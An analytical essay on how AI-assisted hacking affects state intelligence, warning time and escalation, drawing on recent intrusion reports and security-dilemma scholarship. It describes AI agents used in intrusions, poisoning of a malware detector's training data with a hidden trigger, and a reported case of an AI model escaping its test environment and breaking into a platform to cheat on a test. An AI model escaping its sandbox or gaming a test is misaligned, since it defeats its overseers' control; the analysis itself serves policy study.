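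Written orders also give defenders a new source of evidence, because they can sometimes recover and read them. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which the operator's instructions to the agents appeared in Chinese, labelled as human instructions. An order to copy a ministry's mail is much better evidence of intent than a pattern of logins. But defenders need luck or a careless opponent to obtain such a transcript, and a clever opponent could plant a false one. Even a real transcript shows only the orders given so far.

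### Which purpose did the Taiwan intrusion serve?

In the summer of 2026, the Israeli security company Dream happened to find an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from a hacking operation against an Asian government, which the *Financial Times* identified as Taiwan's. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes the hackers as suspected Chinese. According to Lee, they ran up to eight AI agents for four days in early July, mapped 21 government systems and took over at least 85 accounts. The agents copied more than 2,500 personnel records from the justice ministry.

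The operation then spread to the government's IT suppliers, a government email system, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The agents scanned them all in parallel for weaknesses. Dream does not describe the agents getting into the nuclear agency or the energy companies.

This was espionage when judged by its effect, because the hackers copied data and nobody reported any disruption. Lee describes China's hacking of Taiwan in general as industrial-scale espionage in which the hackers switch nothing off. The activity against the energy companies also counts as espionage under the test of capability, because the agents are only known to have scanned them.

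The intention is harder to judge. A saboteur would target energy companies, and Taiwan has good reason to fear a Chinese attack on its power supply. But a nuclear safety agency regulates reactors rather than running them, and its staff records and inspection reports would interest any spy. Dream's account is also unclear on whether a person chose these extra targets or the agents came across them. The framework could adapt during the operation without human intervention, but Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that somebody still had to choose whom to attack and set an objective.

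The best reading is that this was espionage followed by reconnaissance of uncertain purpose. The case also shows that the choice of target is a weaker clue when scanning takes little effort. In the earlier example, a clue raised a minister's estimate of the chance of preparation from 10 to 25 per cent. Suppose the clue was that the intruder had probed an energy company. If AI agents scan whatever is within reach, the share of spying operations that probe one might double from 20 to 40 per cent. Of 100 intrusions, 6 of the 10 preparations and 36 of the 90 spying operations would then show the clue, so the estimate would rise only to 14 per cent. A minister who hasn't noticed that spies now scan more widely would be more alarmed than the evidence justifies.

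Taiwan's digital ministry said in August that its agencies had dealt with an intrusion from overseas that combined manual work with AI agents. It did not name China. Its cyber security institute began issuing alerts on 20 July. If the ministry and Dream are describing the same operation, the agents finished their four days of work before the first alert.

### How much warning is left

A government that wants to talk to its rival before the warning interval runs out must also fit in attribution, which means establishing who carried out the operation and who ordered it, and then get a message through. With every time counted in days:

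*warning interval = time from break-in to a usable effect − time to detect*

*margin = warning interval − time to attribute − time to communicate*

The numbers below are invented. They assume that attribution takes 12 days and communication 3.

| Illustrative case | Break-in to usable effect | Time to detect | Warning interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow intrusion | 180 | 20 | 160 | 145 |
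| Fast intrusion | 5 | 20 | −15 | −30 |
| Fast intrusion, fast detection | 5 | 1 | 4 | −11 |

In the slow case, the government needs 35 days to find the intruder, identify the rival and deliver a message, which leaves 145 days to spare. If the intruder needs only 5 days, the message arrives 30 days too late. Even if defensive AI finds the intruder on the first day, the government is still 11 days short, because working out who is responsible takes up most of the remaining time.

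Attribution that takes weeks is of little use when an intrusion takes days. On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected an intrusion campaign that used a publicly available AI tool, and it confirmed the incident four days later. On 19 November, four weeks after detection, its spokesperson still declined to say who was behind the campaign or what they wanted, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Officials may have known more in private, and a government with its own intelligence agencies might have been quicker.

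A negative margin does not necessarily lead to damage. The rival may never have wanted to cause any, and defenders can remove an intruder without knowing who it is. The Commission was able to act at once by taking several applications offline as a precaution while it investigated, but this interrupted its own services. A minister can't shut down a power grid as readily. When the margin is negative, the government loses the chance to ask the rival a question or warn it before the rival can act.

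### Why fast access is not fast damage

The five-day case assumes that an intruder who controls the right accounts can cause harm immediately. Whether that is true depends on the kind of harm. Switching something off can be easy. The hackers in Ukraine opened circuit breakers with software already installed for that purpose, and an AI agent with the same passwords could probably do so too.

Destroying equipment is much harder. Two water plants may use the same model of controller, but with different programs, and one may control a pump while the other controls a chemical tank. A number in the controller's memory might stand for a pressure, a temperature or a motor's speed, and the only explanation may be on a drawing in the engineers' office. The intruder has to learn which values are dangerous and how long they must last to break something. Even then, protective devices that work independently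 of the network may shut the machine down first, and operators who notice odd readings can take over by hand. A single failed attempt on a turbine may alert the whole plant, so an AI agent has less room for trial and error than it does in an office network. Rehearsal helps, but it requires a copy of the equipment.

AI is beginning to reduce this obstacle. In August 2026 several American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI to develop ways into Siemens controllers, which run pumps and other machinery in water, energy and manufacturing. *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (The Straits Times) reports that, according to the agencies, AI dramatically cut the expertise and time needed. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and capability development, which is closer to preparation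 than to a damaging attack. Even after getting into a controller, the hackers would still have to know what it controls.

Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) found that recent attacks on utilities, including one on American water systems in July 2026, seemed to have caused only limited disruption. In the July attack, hackers targeted more than 100 exposed controllers, and some utilities told customers to boil their water or switched to manual operation, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026). Reports pointed to an Iranian group, though federal officials had not formally blamed Iran by late August. Hackers who reached that many controllers might have done more damage if they had understood the plants, although they may not have wanted to.

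The government's warning margin depends heavily on the engineering, meaning the work of learning how to break the equipment. Suppose the 180 days in the slow case consist of 90 days to gain access and 90 days of engineering. If AI cuts only the access time, to 3 days, the intruder needs 93 days and the government still has a margin of 58 days. If AI also cuts the engineering to 30 days, the total falls to 33 days and the margin to −2. The speed of the break-in therefore matters less than AI agents' rapid movement through office networks might suggest, as long as the engineering remains slow.

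Intruders can also do the engineering before they break in. These estimates count time from the break-in, but hackers who have already worked out in a laboratory how to damage a common type of machine, or who stole a plant's drawings years ago, don't have to repeat that work once inside. An estimate of weeks of warning may therefore be realistic for unusual equipment but much too optimistic for standard equipment.

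### Whether AI helps the intruder or the defender more

These calculations do not show who benefits more when both sides have AI. Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that defenders do in an April 2026 *Lawfare* essay, which summarises a longer article in *International Security*. He distinguishes efficiency, or doing more with less, from effectiveness, which means reliably getting into a system, making it do what the intruder wants and escaping notice. In his view, language models are good at the detection that defenders depend on but bad at producing the original, deceptive work that intruders need.

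He therefore expects AI to help attackers less, and the risk of failure to grow, as an operation becomes more complex, moving from finding flaws to manipulating systems and causing effects. Large organisations also have more data for their defensive AI. Defenders should have the greatest advantage when states target big, well-funded organisations, so he thinks AI will probably make cyber conflict between states milder. He allows, however, that if hacking gets harder, a state may gamble on a single dramatic strike, raising the risk of escalation it did not expect.

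The Anthropic case fits this argument. Most of the intrusions failed, and the agents relied almost entirely on known tools that a well-equipped defender can detect. Maschmeyer also discusses hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government in early 2026. They needed more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, another group had stolen over 15 times as much data without AI.

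Events since April support his point about efficiency. Meyers told Korean reporters that AI mainly adds speed and scale to existing methods, and that organisations with good round-the-clock monitoring can still detect it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. In at least one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, into a Greek government body, the agents got in partly by using data the operator already had from years earlier. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled the volume of their attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to open models, according to Lee.

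Maschmeyer's claim that AI adds little to effectiveness has held up less well. The clearest evidence against it is AISI's test of OpenAI's newest models. He thought the limits of language models were built in and unlikely to simply disappear, but at least the limits on getting into a difficult network are disappearing quickly. The test does not challenge his point about deception, because nobody was defending the network.

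SilkParasite, a hacking group, is more directly relevant to deception. Bitdefender found seven families of the group's remote-access software, five of them previously unknown, and signs that the group had used AI to write them. The group changes its infrastructure and files between operations, which makes them harder to detect or link to one another. Uren regards this as the first convincing example of a competent spying group building AI into its regular work. The case is evidence that AI can support deception when disciplined people direct it, but the signs of AI use are not conclusive, and Bitdefender did detect the group.

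Maschmeyer's forecast depends partly on defenders repairing flaws about as quickly as AI finds them, and that condition already looks doubtful. He warned that bureaucracy often determines how fast repairs happen, and when most of the exploits that CrowdStrike records come within 48 hours, many organisations will be too slow. His prediction that weak defenders would suffer most has held up better, given what happened to the small water utilities.

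The evidence so far suggests that AI has made intruders more efficient and better at breaking in, but nobody has shown publicly that it lets them stay hidden from a capable security team for long. That would help defenders, but it could still leave ministers with more intrusions to interpret. Suppose a rival used to run 20 intrusions a year and defenders caught a quarter of them, which gave ministers five cases. If the rival uses AI agents to run 200 and defenders use better detection to catch half, ministers have 100. Defenders will also catch many of them early, when there is more time to respond but the intruder has done less to reveal a purpose. Even an agent that is easily detected and collects little intelligence may therefore cause a great deal of suspicion.

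### Highly autonomous cyber agents

In all of these cases, people still chose the main targets and built or adjusted the system. A highly autonomous cyber agent would need much less human involvement. The term means an AI system that could plan and carry out complex operations against well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, as skilfully as a sophisticated criminal group or perhaps an intelligence agency. Besides breaking into computers, it would have to obtain computing power and money, coordinate copies of itself, avoid discovery and recover when somebody shut part of it down. A state with such agents could enter far more of a rival's military networks at once, including some that might also serve nuclear forces.

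One forecast is that these agents will arrive between 2028 and 2030. It extends two trends. METR, an independent evaluator of AI, estimated that AI's software engineering abilities were doubling every seven months, and AISI estimated eight months for cyber abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that agents at the end of 2026 can handle work that would take an expert 40 hours, and that a months-long operation corresponds to 500 hours. Agents would then have to improve by a factor of 12.5, or about 3.6 doublings. At eight months per doubling, that would take 29 months, until the spring of 2029. At four months per doubling, they would get there in early 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting point, and on the doubtful assumption that a long intrusion is only a longer version of a short task.

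Current models are already close to the definition in some respects. AISI's test showed that they can get through a hardened network without help. There are also early signs of self-financing. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon observed a campaign in which hackers' agents stole keys to paid AI services and used those services to search for more keys. People had set up the campaign, but it suggests that an agent would not need a government's budget to keep running.

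Other parts of the definition are still unmet. An analyst at Google said after the Vapor Panda campaign that there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved, according to iTnews. The published intrusions by agents lasted days, and no public test shows one surviving for weeks against defenders who are looking for it. The forecast of 2028 now looks late for the break-in itself, but it is still a reasonable guess for an agent that can stay hidden in a rival's network for as long as Volt Typhoon did. If such an agent appears sooner, governments may not know at first, because it would be good at avoiding detection.

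## Why a defender may assume the worst

A government that detects a hundred intrusions a year instead of five might become alarmed, even though it could treat them all as spying and clean up after each one. International relations scholars have long argued that two countries that only want to be safe can frighten each other into a fight.

### The security dilemma

The German scholar John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them worry that the others will attack, so each gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives everyone more to fear even if nobody wants a war.

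Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the ways a state makes itself more secure make other states less secure. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended.

Jervis thinks the dilemma comes mostly from the fear of exploitation, or of what a state would lose if it showed restraint and its rival didn't. A country that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does, while a more fragile one may have to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. A minister whose warning time shrinks from months to days is less able to wait.

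The same fear can lead a minister to treat an intruder as a saboteur while believing that it is probably a spy. Let *p* be the chance that the intruder is preparing an attack, *L* the loss that acting now would prevent if so, and *C* the cost of acting against a rival that was only spying. Acting makes sense when:

*p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (C + L)*

If *L* is 90 and *C* is 10, both invented values, the cut-off is 10 per cent. A minister who puts the chance of preparation at 25 per cent would then act, even though they think spying is three times as likely. But if acting means a military strike that could start a war, *C* might be 900, and the minister should act only if at least about 91 per cent sure. The cut-off also rises if engineers can remove the intruder, because force then prevents little extra loss.

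Jervis identified two conditions that make the dilemma worse. One is that offensive preparations look the same as defensive ones. Strengthening a missile silo protects the missile without making a first strike any easier, so a rival can watch the work without much alarm. A land-based missile is more worrying because it can serve for retaliation or for a surprise attack. The other condition is that attacking is easier than defending. Together they give four possible worlds:

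| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states are tempted to strike first | The dilemma remains, but both sides can often be secure |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Hacking belongs in the top row, since a spy and a saboteur need much the same access. The column is harder to choose. Lohn collected nine arguments that offence has the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defence does. The choice is hard partly because "advantage" covers both cost and timing. Jervis asked whether a dollar spent on attack buys more than a dollar spent on defence, which affects arms races, and whether a state gains by striking first, which affects crises. AI could make defence cheaper and still leave a reason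 to strike first, because a hacker's access is useless once defenders find and close it.

A false belief about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage can do as much harm as a true one. Before 1914 most European leaders thought the attacker would win quickly, and once war seemed likely they felt strong pressure to move first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. If ministers come to believe that nobody can stop hackers who use AI, they will feel similar pressure even if Maschmeyer is right that AI mostly helps large defenders.

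### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan applied this reasoning to hacking. He argued that two states that distrust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems, even if neither wants to do harm.

He starts from the premise that a state has to break in early if it wants the option of attacking later. A government can design and test a missile at home, but its hackers have to learn a rival's network from the inside, and what they learn may be useless anywhere else. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, the malicious code that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It took months and perhaps years of reconnaissance, and nobody could have used the result against North Korean centrifuges. A state that waits for a crisis before starting this work is almost certainly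 too late.

AI could weaken the incentive to intrude early. If agents can get into a network within days, a government can leave a rival's grid alone until it has a reason to go in. However, the engineering needed to break a particular machine is still slow, and governments that can get into networks easily have less reason to hold back in the meantime. The incentive is therefore likely to last longest for the most destructive operations, which worry defenders most.

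Buchanan's second premise is that a state may break into another state's networks to defend itself. He describes a case in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (2017). The NSA got into the networks of Chinese military hackers, studied their tools and used what it learned to prepare American defences. American policymakers didn't regard such operations as offensive, but Chinese officials would probably have disagreed if they had found the Americans inside.

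The next premise is that the target can't tell why the intruder is there. Even an honest intruder would struggle to convince the target of its intentions, because admitting to the intrusion reveals its access and a promise only to read files isn't credible.

The last premise is that the target therefore responds as if it were under threat. American officials did so in 1998 and 1999, in the case known as Moonlight Maze, when they found that Russian hackers had broken into unclassified government networks. According to Buchanan and Cunningham, a senior White House official called it "cyberwar reconnaissance", and the deputy defence secretary told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. The US government then hacked into Russian computers to learn more. A Russian official who discovered that operation would also have had to work out whether it was espionage or preparation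 for an attack.

Moonlight Maze partly supports Buchanan's argument. It is good evidence that one intrusion can lead to another and that officials are quick to use the language of war. But the Americans responded to the spying with spying of their own. Using force would be a further step, which probably requires a crisis.

### The danger in a US-China crisis

Buchanan and Cunningham examined that step for a confrontation between the United States and China, such as one over Taiwan. They studied leaders' statements, military writings, organisation and the rules for approving operations, because the two countries had not faced a military crisis since they began building up their hacking forces in the mid-2000s.

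Leaders might treat an intrusion as preparation for an attack and use force for several reasons. Commanders may fear losing a system they need if they wait. The crisis will already have persuaded leaders that the rival is hostile. Surprise can turn to anger, which makes people more willing to take risks. The people making the decision may not know that such intrusions are routine, and the specialists who do may not be in the room. But leaders could also decide that the threat is mostly bluster, or serious but not worth a war.

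The study found that American officials knew about the danger and had become less worried by it. In 2012 President Obama signed a secret directive, which Edward Snowden leaked the following year. It told agencies to identify foreign targets and develop ways to attack them. It also required the president's approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have significant consequences, including intelligence gathering. In 2018 the first Trump administration relaxed the system and gave military commanders more freedom. By then US Cyber Command was arguing that its efforts to counter rivals' hacking would not provoke retaliation that amounted to armed conflict.

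Chinese military writers understood the technical problem just as well. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, says that surveillance and attack use essentially the same methods and that an operator can switch from one to the other by pressing a key. Xi Jinping warned in a 2016 speech that an intruder could lie hidden for years and become active at any time. Yet the 2013 book also says that cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to set off a crisis or a war, and it doesn't explain how that fits with how easily an operator can switch to attack. Buchanan and Cunningham found no evidence that the Chinese military had procedures to stop its spying from looking like preparation for an attack.

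They worried most about how the two attitudes would combine. The Chinese seemed not to have thought much about the risk of escalation, and the Americans thought they could manage it, so each government might enter a crisis confident that the other would not find its intrusions, misread them or answer them with force. In 2020 the two countries also had no official talks on military hacking and no crisis line dedicated to cyber incidents.

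This half of the study is weaker because the Chinese sources were scarce and some were old. Chinese planners may have considered the risk in documents that outsiders can't read, or dismissed it because they thought hacking could do little harm. The study acknowledges these limits and concludes that its evidence neither clearly supports the fear of inadvertent escalation nor shows it to be a myth.

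If a crisis had come in the 2010s, China would have had a strong reason not to fight over an intrusion, because American conventional forces were far superior. Its restraint would therefore have been weak evidence about whether hacking is dangerous in itself. China's reason for restraint weakens as the military balance evens out.

### AI defences as a new reason to break in

Defenders use AI to catch intruders. In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffman (2021) argued that this AI could also give states another reason to break into each other's networks. He presented this as a possible worst case.

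He begins with how these defences work. A machine-learning system that detects malicious software learns from many examples what such software looks like. An attacker who knows what the system has learned can disguise a file to get past it. Researchers at Skylight Cyber did this to an antivirus product made by Cylance. They found that its model strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. When they added those strings to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84 per cent of the files as harmless. Cylance disputed that this was a universal bypass and said it had quickly fixed the flaw.

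A state that wants to defeat the defences of a closed military network can't work from public information, as Skylight could, and testing those defences from outside may alert the defender. Its best option may be to break in early and steal the model or its training data. It could also sabotage the training. In one experiment, researchers tampered with 1 per cent of the training data, and the finished model then accepted 97 per cent of malicious files that carried a secret mark.

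Engineers can patch a flaw in ordinary software, but to fix a flaw in an AI model they have to retrain it, and training it to resist one trick can leave it open to another. If no model can resist every trick, the defender needs to know which ones a particular rival will use. The surest way to find out is to look inside the rival's network, as the NSA did with the Chinese hackers.

Each side therefore has more reason to break in and more reason to panic when it finds that the other has done so. A rival that copies a defensive model may only want to improve its own, but the victim has to consider that the rival now knows how to get past the copied model. Hoffman adds that an attack tailored to one version of a model may stop working when the defender updates the model, so a state that has prepared such an attack may be tempted to use it first.

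Later evidence supports his conclusion less well than it supports his assumption that automated defences would become good enough to matter. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform, to cheat on a test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost at once with the help of AI agents. This was one incident at one company, but AI-assisted detection is the kind of defence he had in mind.

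Hoffman's conclusion needs different evidence, such as a state breaking into a rival's network to copy or corrupt its defensive AI. In the campaigns that Anthropic, Kaspersky and CrowdStrike reported in 2025 and 2026, the hackers seem to have been after ordinary secrets. This is only weak evidence against Hoffman, because if a defensive model were stolen from a military network, both governments would want to keep the theft secret.

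Attackers may also have an easier way around these defences. Hoffman cites a calculation by Sven Krasser, CrowdStrike's chief scientist, about a detector that catches 99 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 gets through is:

*1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3 per cent*

An AI agent can easily make 500 attempts without stealing anybody's model. But the detector would raise about 495 alarms, too many for a spy who wants to stay in the network for years. Where a defender uses a commercial product, a rival can buy a copy and study it on its own systems. The incentive Hoffman describes is therefore probably real but narrow, and strongest for custom-built defences on closed networks. Those are also the networks where a government would be most alarmed to find an intruder.

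### If states expect to be spied on

The best reason to doubt this is that governments already know their rivals spy on them and mostly tolerate it. Joshua Rovner, who spent a year as a scholar-in-residence at the NSA and Cyber Command, developed this view in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019). He describes most hacking between states as a continuation of old-fashioned spying. Rivals race to collect and use information, try to undermine each other's morale and alliances, sabotage each other's capabilities, and put assets in place to gather intelligence in case of war. He thinks theories about war are a poor guide to such hacking because none of these activities is a test of military strength.

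On this view, a government that finds an intruder has little reason to panic. In *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (2020), Rovner points out that nobody would believe a threat to answer espionage with violence, which may be why small states have spied on large ones for centuries. Rivals can also develop informal rules. During the Cold War, Soviet and American intelligence officers expected rough treatment from each other but came to leave each other's families alone.

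Some Chinese scholars hold a similar view. Buchanan and Cunningham cite Liu Yangyue of China's National University of Defense Technology, who argues that states under cyber attack don't inevitably assume the worst.

President Trump gave this view unusually direct support in May 2026. Flying home from a summit in Beijing, he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed cyberattacks and espionage by both countries, and said, "We spy like hell on them too" (Nextgov, *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China*, 2026). By his account, each leader raised the other side's hacking, and neither seems to have treated it as a reason for confrontation.

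The reporters also asked him about Chinese intrusions into American power and water systems. He replied, "Well, you don't know that," and added that it was "very possible". He had defended spying as something that everybody does, but he didn't extend that defense to planting the means of sabotage. He questioned whether anyone could know that China was doing it, and so left open whether the intrusions were more than espionage. But a president who has just left a friendly summit has other reasons to avoid an accusation, so the remark is weak evidence of his views.

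Rovner makes a similar distinction. He thinks threats can deter major attacks on critical infrastructure, because such attacks could seriously harm civilians and would invite a "ferocious response". Tolerating an intrusion therefore depends on believing that it won't become such an attack. The defender at the power company can't be sure of that, and the intruder can't prove it.

When American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage, the published response was to warn companies and remove the hackers. A government can evidently tolerate preparation as well as spying, as long as it doesn't expect the rival to attack soon, but a crisis changes that expectation.

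In *China's Cyber Crisis Management*, Segal expects Washington and Beijing to accept cyber espionage as a constant in their relationship and to react less to each other's complaints about it. But he warns that hacking during a crisis could make the crisis worse and provoke a physical military response. This is because, as in the earlier example of troop movements, the minister is already more suspicious before the engineers find anything.

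A crisis can also lead a government to find more intrusions. Buchanan and Cunningham note that states strengthen their network defences when tension rises and so become more likely to discover intruders, including some who have been there for years. AI could make this effect much larger. Suppose a rival has 40 old intrusions hidden in a country's networks and the defenders usually find two a month. When a crisis begins, the defenders set AI agents to search every sensitive system and find 20 in a week. That is ten months' worth of discoveries, and ministers may well take them for the opening of an attack, even though the rival has done nothing new.

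American officials had a mild version of this experience in 1998, during a period of tension with Iraq. In a case known as Solar Sunrise, intruders got into the US military's logistics and communications networks, and the general in charge of information operations worried that they could disrupt a deployment. Several parts of the government began preparing a response. Investigators then traced the intrusion to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. The officials had time to investigate because they were not in a major crisis.

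## Sending signals with operations meant to stay secret

If a government finds 20 old intrusions in one week of a crisis, the rival behind them may want to explain that they have nothing to do with it. Or the rival may welcome the discovery, hoping that fear of a blackout will make the government back down. Either way, the rival has to convince a minister who knows that states lie about hacking.

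### What makes a signal believable

A government that is bluffing can make the same threat as one that means it, so the listener learns little from words alone. A threat becomes believable when a bluffer would lose too much by making it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make threats believable. Sinking costs means spending money up front that they can't recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. Tying hands means setting up a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. A president who promises on television to defend an ally has tied their hands if voters would punish a retreat. Fearon calls that punishment an audience cost.

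Some invented numbers show why it matters how much a government gives up to send a signal. Suppose a government that cares deeply about an island values it at 100, and one that cares little values it at 20. If a signal would make the rival give way, the first government should be willing to give up as much as 100 to send it, and the second only 20. If the signal requires giving up 50, the rival can infer that the sender cares deeply about the island. If it requires only 5, both kinds of government would send it, so its likelihood ratio under Bayes' rule is one and the rival learns nothing about which kind it faces.

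When leaders tie their hands, a bluffer pays only if the rival calls the bluff. Let *q* be the chance of that, *V* the value of the prize and *A* the audience cost. Bluffing is worthwhile when:

*(1 − q) × V > q × A*

With *V* at 20 and *A* at 50, a bluff is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival calls it is below 29 per cent (20 ÷ 70). If nobody is watching, *A* is zero and a state loses nothing when its bluff is called.

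A real signal can sink costs and tie hands at once. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops does both, because it costs money and also makes victory more likely if war comes. Some governments in his model still bluff. Quek's experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* nevertheless support the basic prediction. They tested these two mechanisms and two others, and found that each can make a signal more credible when the costs are high.

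Secret access is a weak signal by either of Fearon's standards. A state may have spent years getting into a power company, but the other government doesn't see that effort. And a leader who has told nobody about a threat can drop it without embarrassment.

### What the message has to contain

A believable threat can still fail if the other side doesn't know how to respond. The minister needs to know who is making the threat, what they want, what will happen if the government refuses, and what won't happen if it agrees. Senders easily neglect the last part, but a government that expects a blackout either way has no reason to give in.

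Suppose the rival leaves a harmless program on the power company's control computers for the engineers to find. The engineers can't be sure who left it, and because it comes with no demand, they may take it for a failed attack. The rival could send an ambassador to say that it left the program and what it wants. But it still couldn't prove that it would leave the grid alone afterwards, because the minister can't check that it has given up all its other access.

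### Showing access can destroy it

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes a problem with what it calls clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an enemy learns of them. It explains the problem using the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but doesn't tell the Americans. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a way of disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics may not, because the enemy can repair the flaw. A state that hides such a capability deters nobody with it. If the state claims to have the capability but offers no proof, the enemy may not believe it, and if the state demonstrates the capability, it risks losing it.

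Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* suggests that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability ask whether it has other ways to do the same job and whether the rival could easily counter the capability. In peacetime rivalry, the paper expects states to be more likely to reveal capabilities that they can duplicate and that the rival may struggle to counter. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s for jamming Soviet military command. The Americans apparently kept quiet about it because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But in 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to Soviet pilots and controllers. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

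A stolen password for the power company fails the test because the company can change it in an afternoon. A design flaw in a widely used industrial controller is a better candidate, since utilities might need years to replace the equipment.

Deception can partly solve this problem. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, similarly argues that a state can disclose what it is able to do while withholding the technical details. States have less room to do this with cyber operations than with aircraft, because a government that threatens a particular dam shows the dam's engineers where to look.

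### Uncertain effects and ambiguous silence

A state that threatens a cyber attack may not know how well the attack would work. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) explains why cyber operations seldom escalate, but the technical features it describes also weaken threats. An air force can use the same bomb on a hangar or a factory, whereas malicious code that stops one system may do nothing to another that runs a later version of the same software. The WannaCry attack of 2017 caused billions of dollars of damage, almost all of it on machines running an old version of Windows.

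Access also expires. General Paul Nakasone, who then led US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its capabilities "rarely last 6 months", whereas a guided bomb might remain usable for ten years or more. A state that threatens a cyber attack may therefore be unable to carry it out a few months later, and may discover this only when it tries.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. If a cyberattack causes a blackout and the government does nothing visible in return, the attacker may conclude that the government is weak, that it chose restraint, or that it is already inside the attacker's networks and waiting. Unlike a missile in its silo, secret access to a network doesn't show the attacker that the government has a way to retaliate.

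The publicly known record fits this pessimism. *Cyber Compellence* (Jensen, Valeriano and Maness, 2017) reviewed states' attempts to coerce one another by hacking between 2000 and 2014. Spying yielded information and disruption harassed rivals, but neither produced an observable near-term change in rivals' behaviour. Concessions were rare and usually followed American operations, often ones that degraded the target's systems. The study would miss governments that gave in quietly, so it probably understates how often coercion worked.

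*Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) argues that a state could turn the fragility of access to its advantage by privately sending a rival's leaders a demand, along with details of a flaw in their systems that they hadn't found. The sender gives up a flaw it could have exploited, which makes the disclosure a sunk-cost signal. The rival also gets a hint of what else the sender holds, and can judge how much the sender cares from the flaw it chose to reveal. Revealing a way to cut off a region's water would signal more than revealing a way into a database. Because the exchange is private, the rival can concede without humiliation.

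Giving up an exploitable flaw is the best way so far to send a signal with a secret operation, but it works only for a state with plenty of flaws to spare. Neuman and Poznansky admit that giving up one flaw may expose others that use the same way in, and that the rival may misread the signal. They also doubt that hacking can win large concessions; Taiwan, for example, won't surrender its sovereignty to prevent a train derailment.

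### The Russian power grid, June 2019

On 15 June 2019, Sanger and Perlroth (2019) reported in the *New York Times* that the United States had stepped up its intrusions into Russia's electric grid and placed code there and in other targets. Current and former officials, interviewed over three months, described this as a warning to President Putin. According to CNN (2019), the newspaper said the code was potentially crippling and would also let the United States strike if a serious conflict broke out. The United States had been probing the grid since at least 2012, but *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says* (Bloomberg News) noted there was no evidence it had ever turned off the power.

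If this was a signal, it was sent through hidden code and a newspaper story, but mainly through the story. National Security Council officials told the *Times* that they had no national security concerns about the story's details. President Trump then wrote that the story was "NOT TRUE" and accused the newspaper of "a virtual act of Treason". Two officials had told the reporters they believed he hadn't been briefed in any detail, and others described a reluctance to tell him in case he reversed the operations or talked about them to foreign officials. A law passed the previous year allowed the defence secretary to approve such activity without him.

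The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Trump had categorically refuted the report, but that if American agencies were doing this without informing their president, cyber war was hypothetically possible. He also said that foreign hackers had attacked strategic parts of the Russian economy many times before, according to *Kremlin Says Report on Alleged U.S. Power Grid Incursion Is Worrying* (The Moscow Times, 2019). The columnist Bershidsky, in *Russia's Power Grid Is an Easy Target for U.S. Hacking* (2019), thought the real message was that Russia could be attacked without the White House's authorisation. That message would alarm a rival, and the officials presumably did not mean to send it.

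Nobody said what Russia should do, either. The Internet Governance Project asked what would satisfy the Americans, short of Russia giving up hacking altogether. It compared the operation to laying a minefield, which deters by being in place, and asked whether it was a response to Russian intrusions into the American grid, which Washington had publicly blamed on Moscow in 2018. On that reading, the message was that the United States would cut Russia's power if Russia cut American power. A Russian official could probably have worked out that condition, but nobody had stated it.

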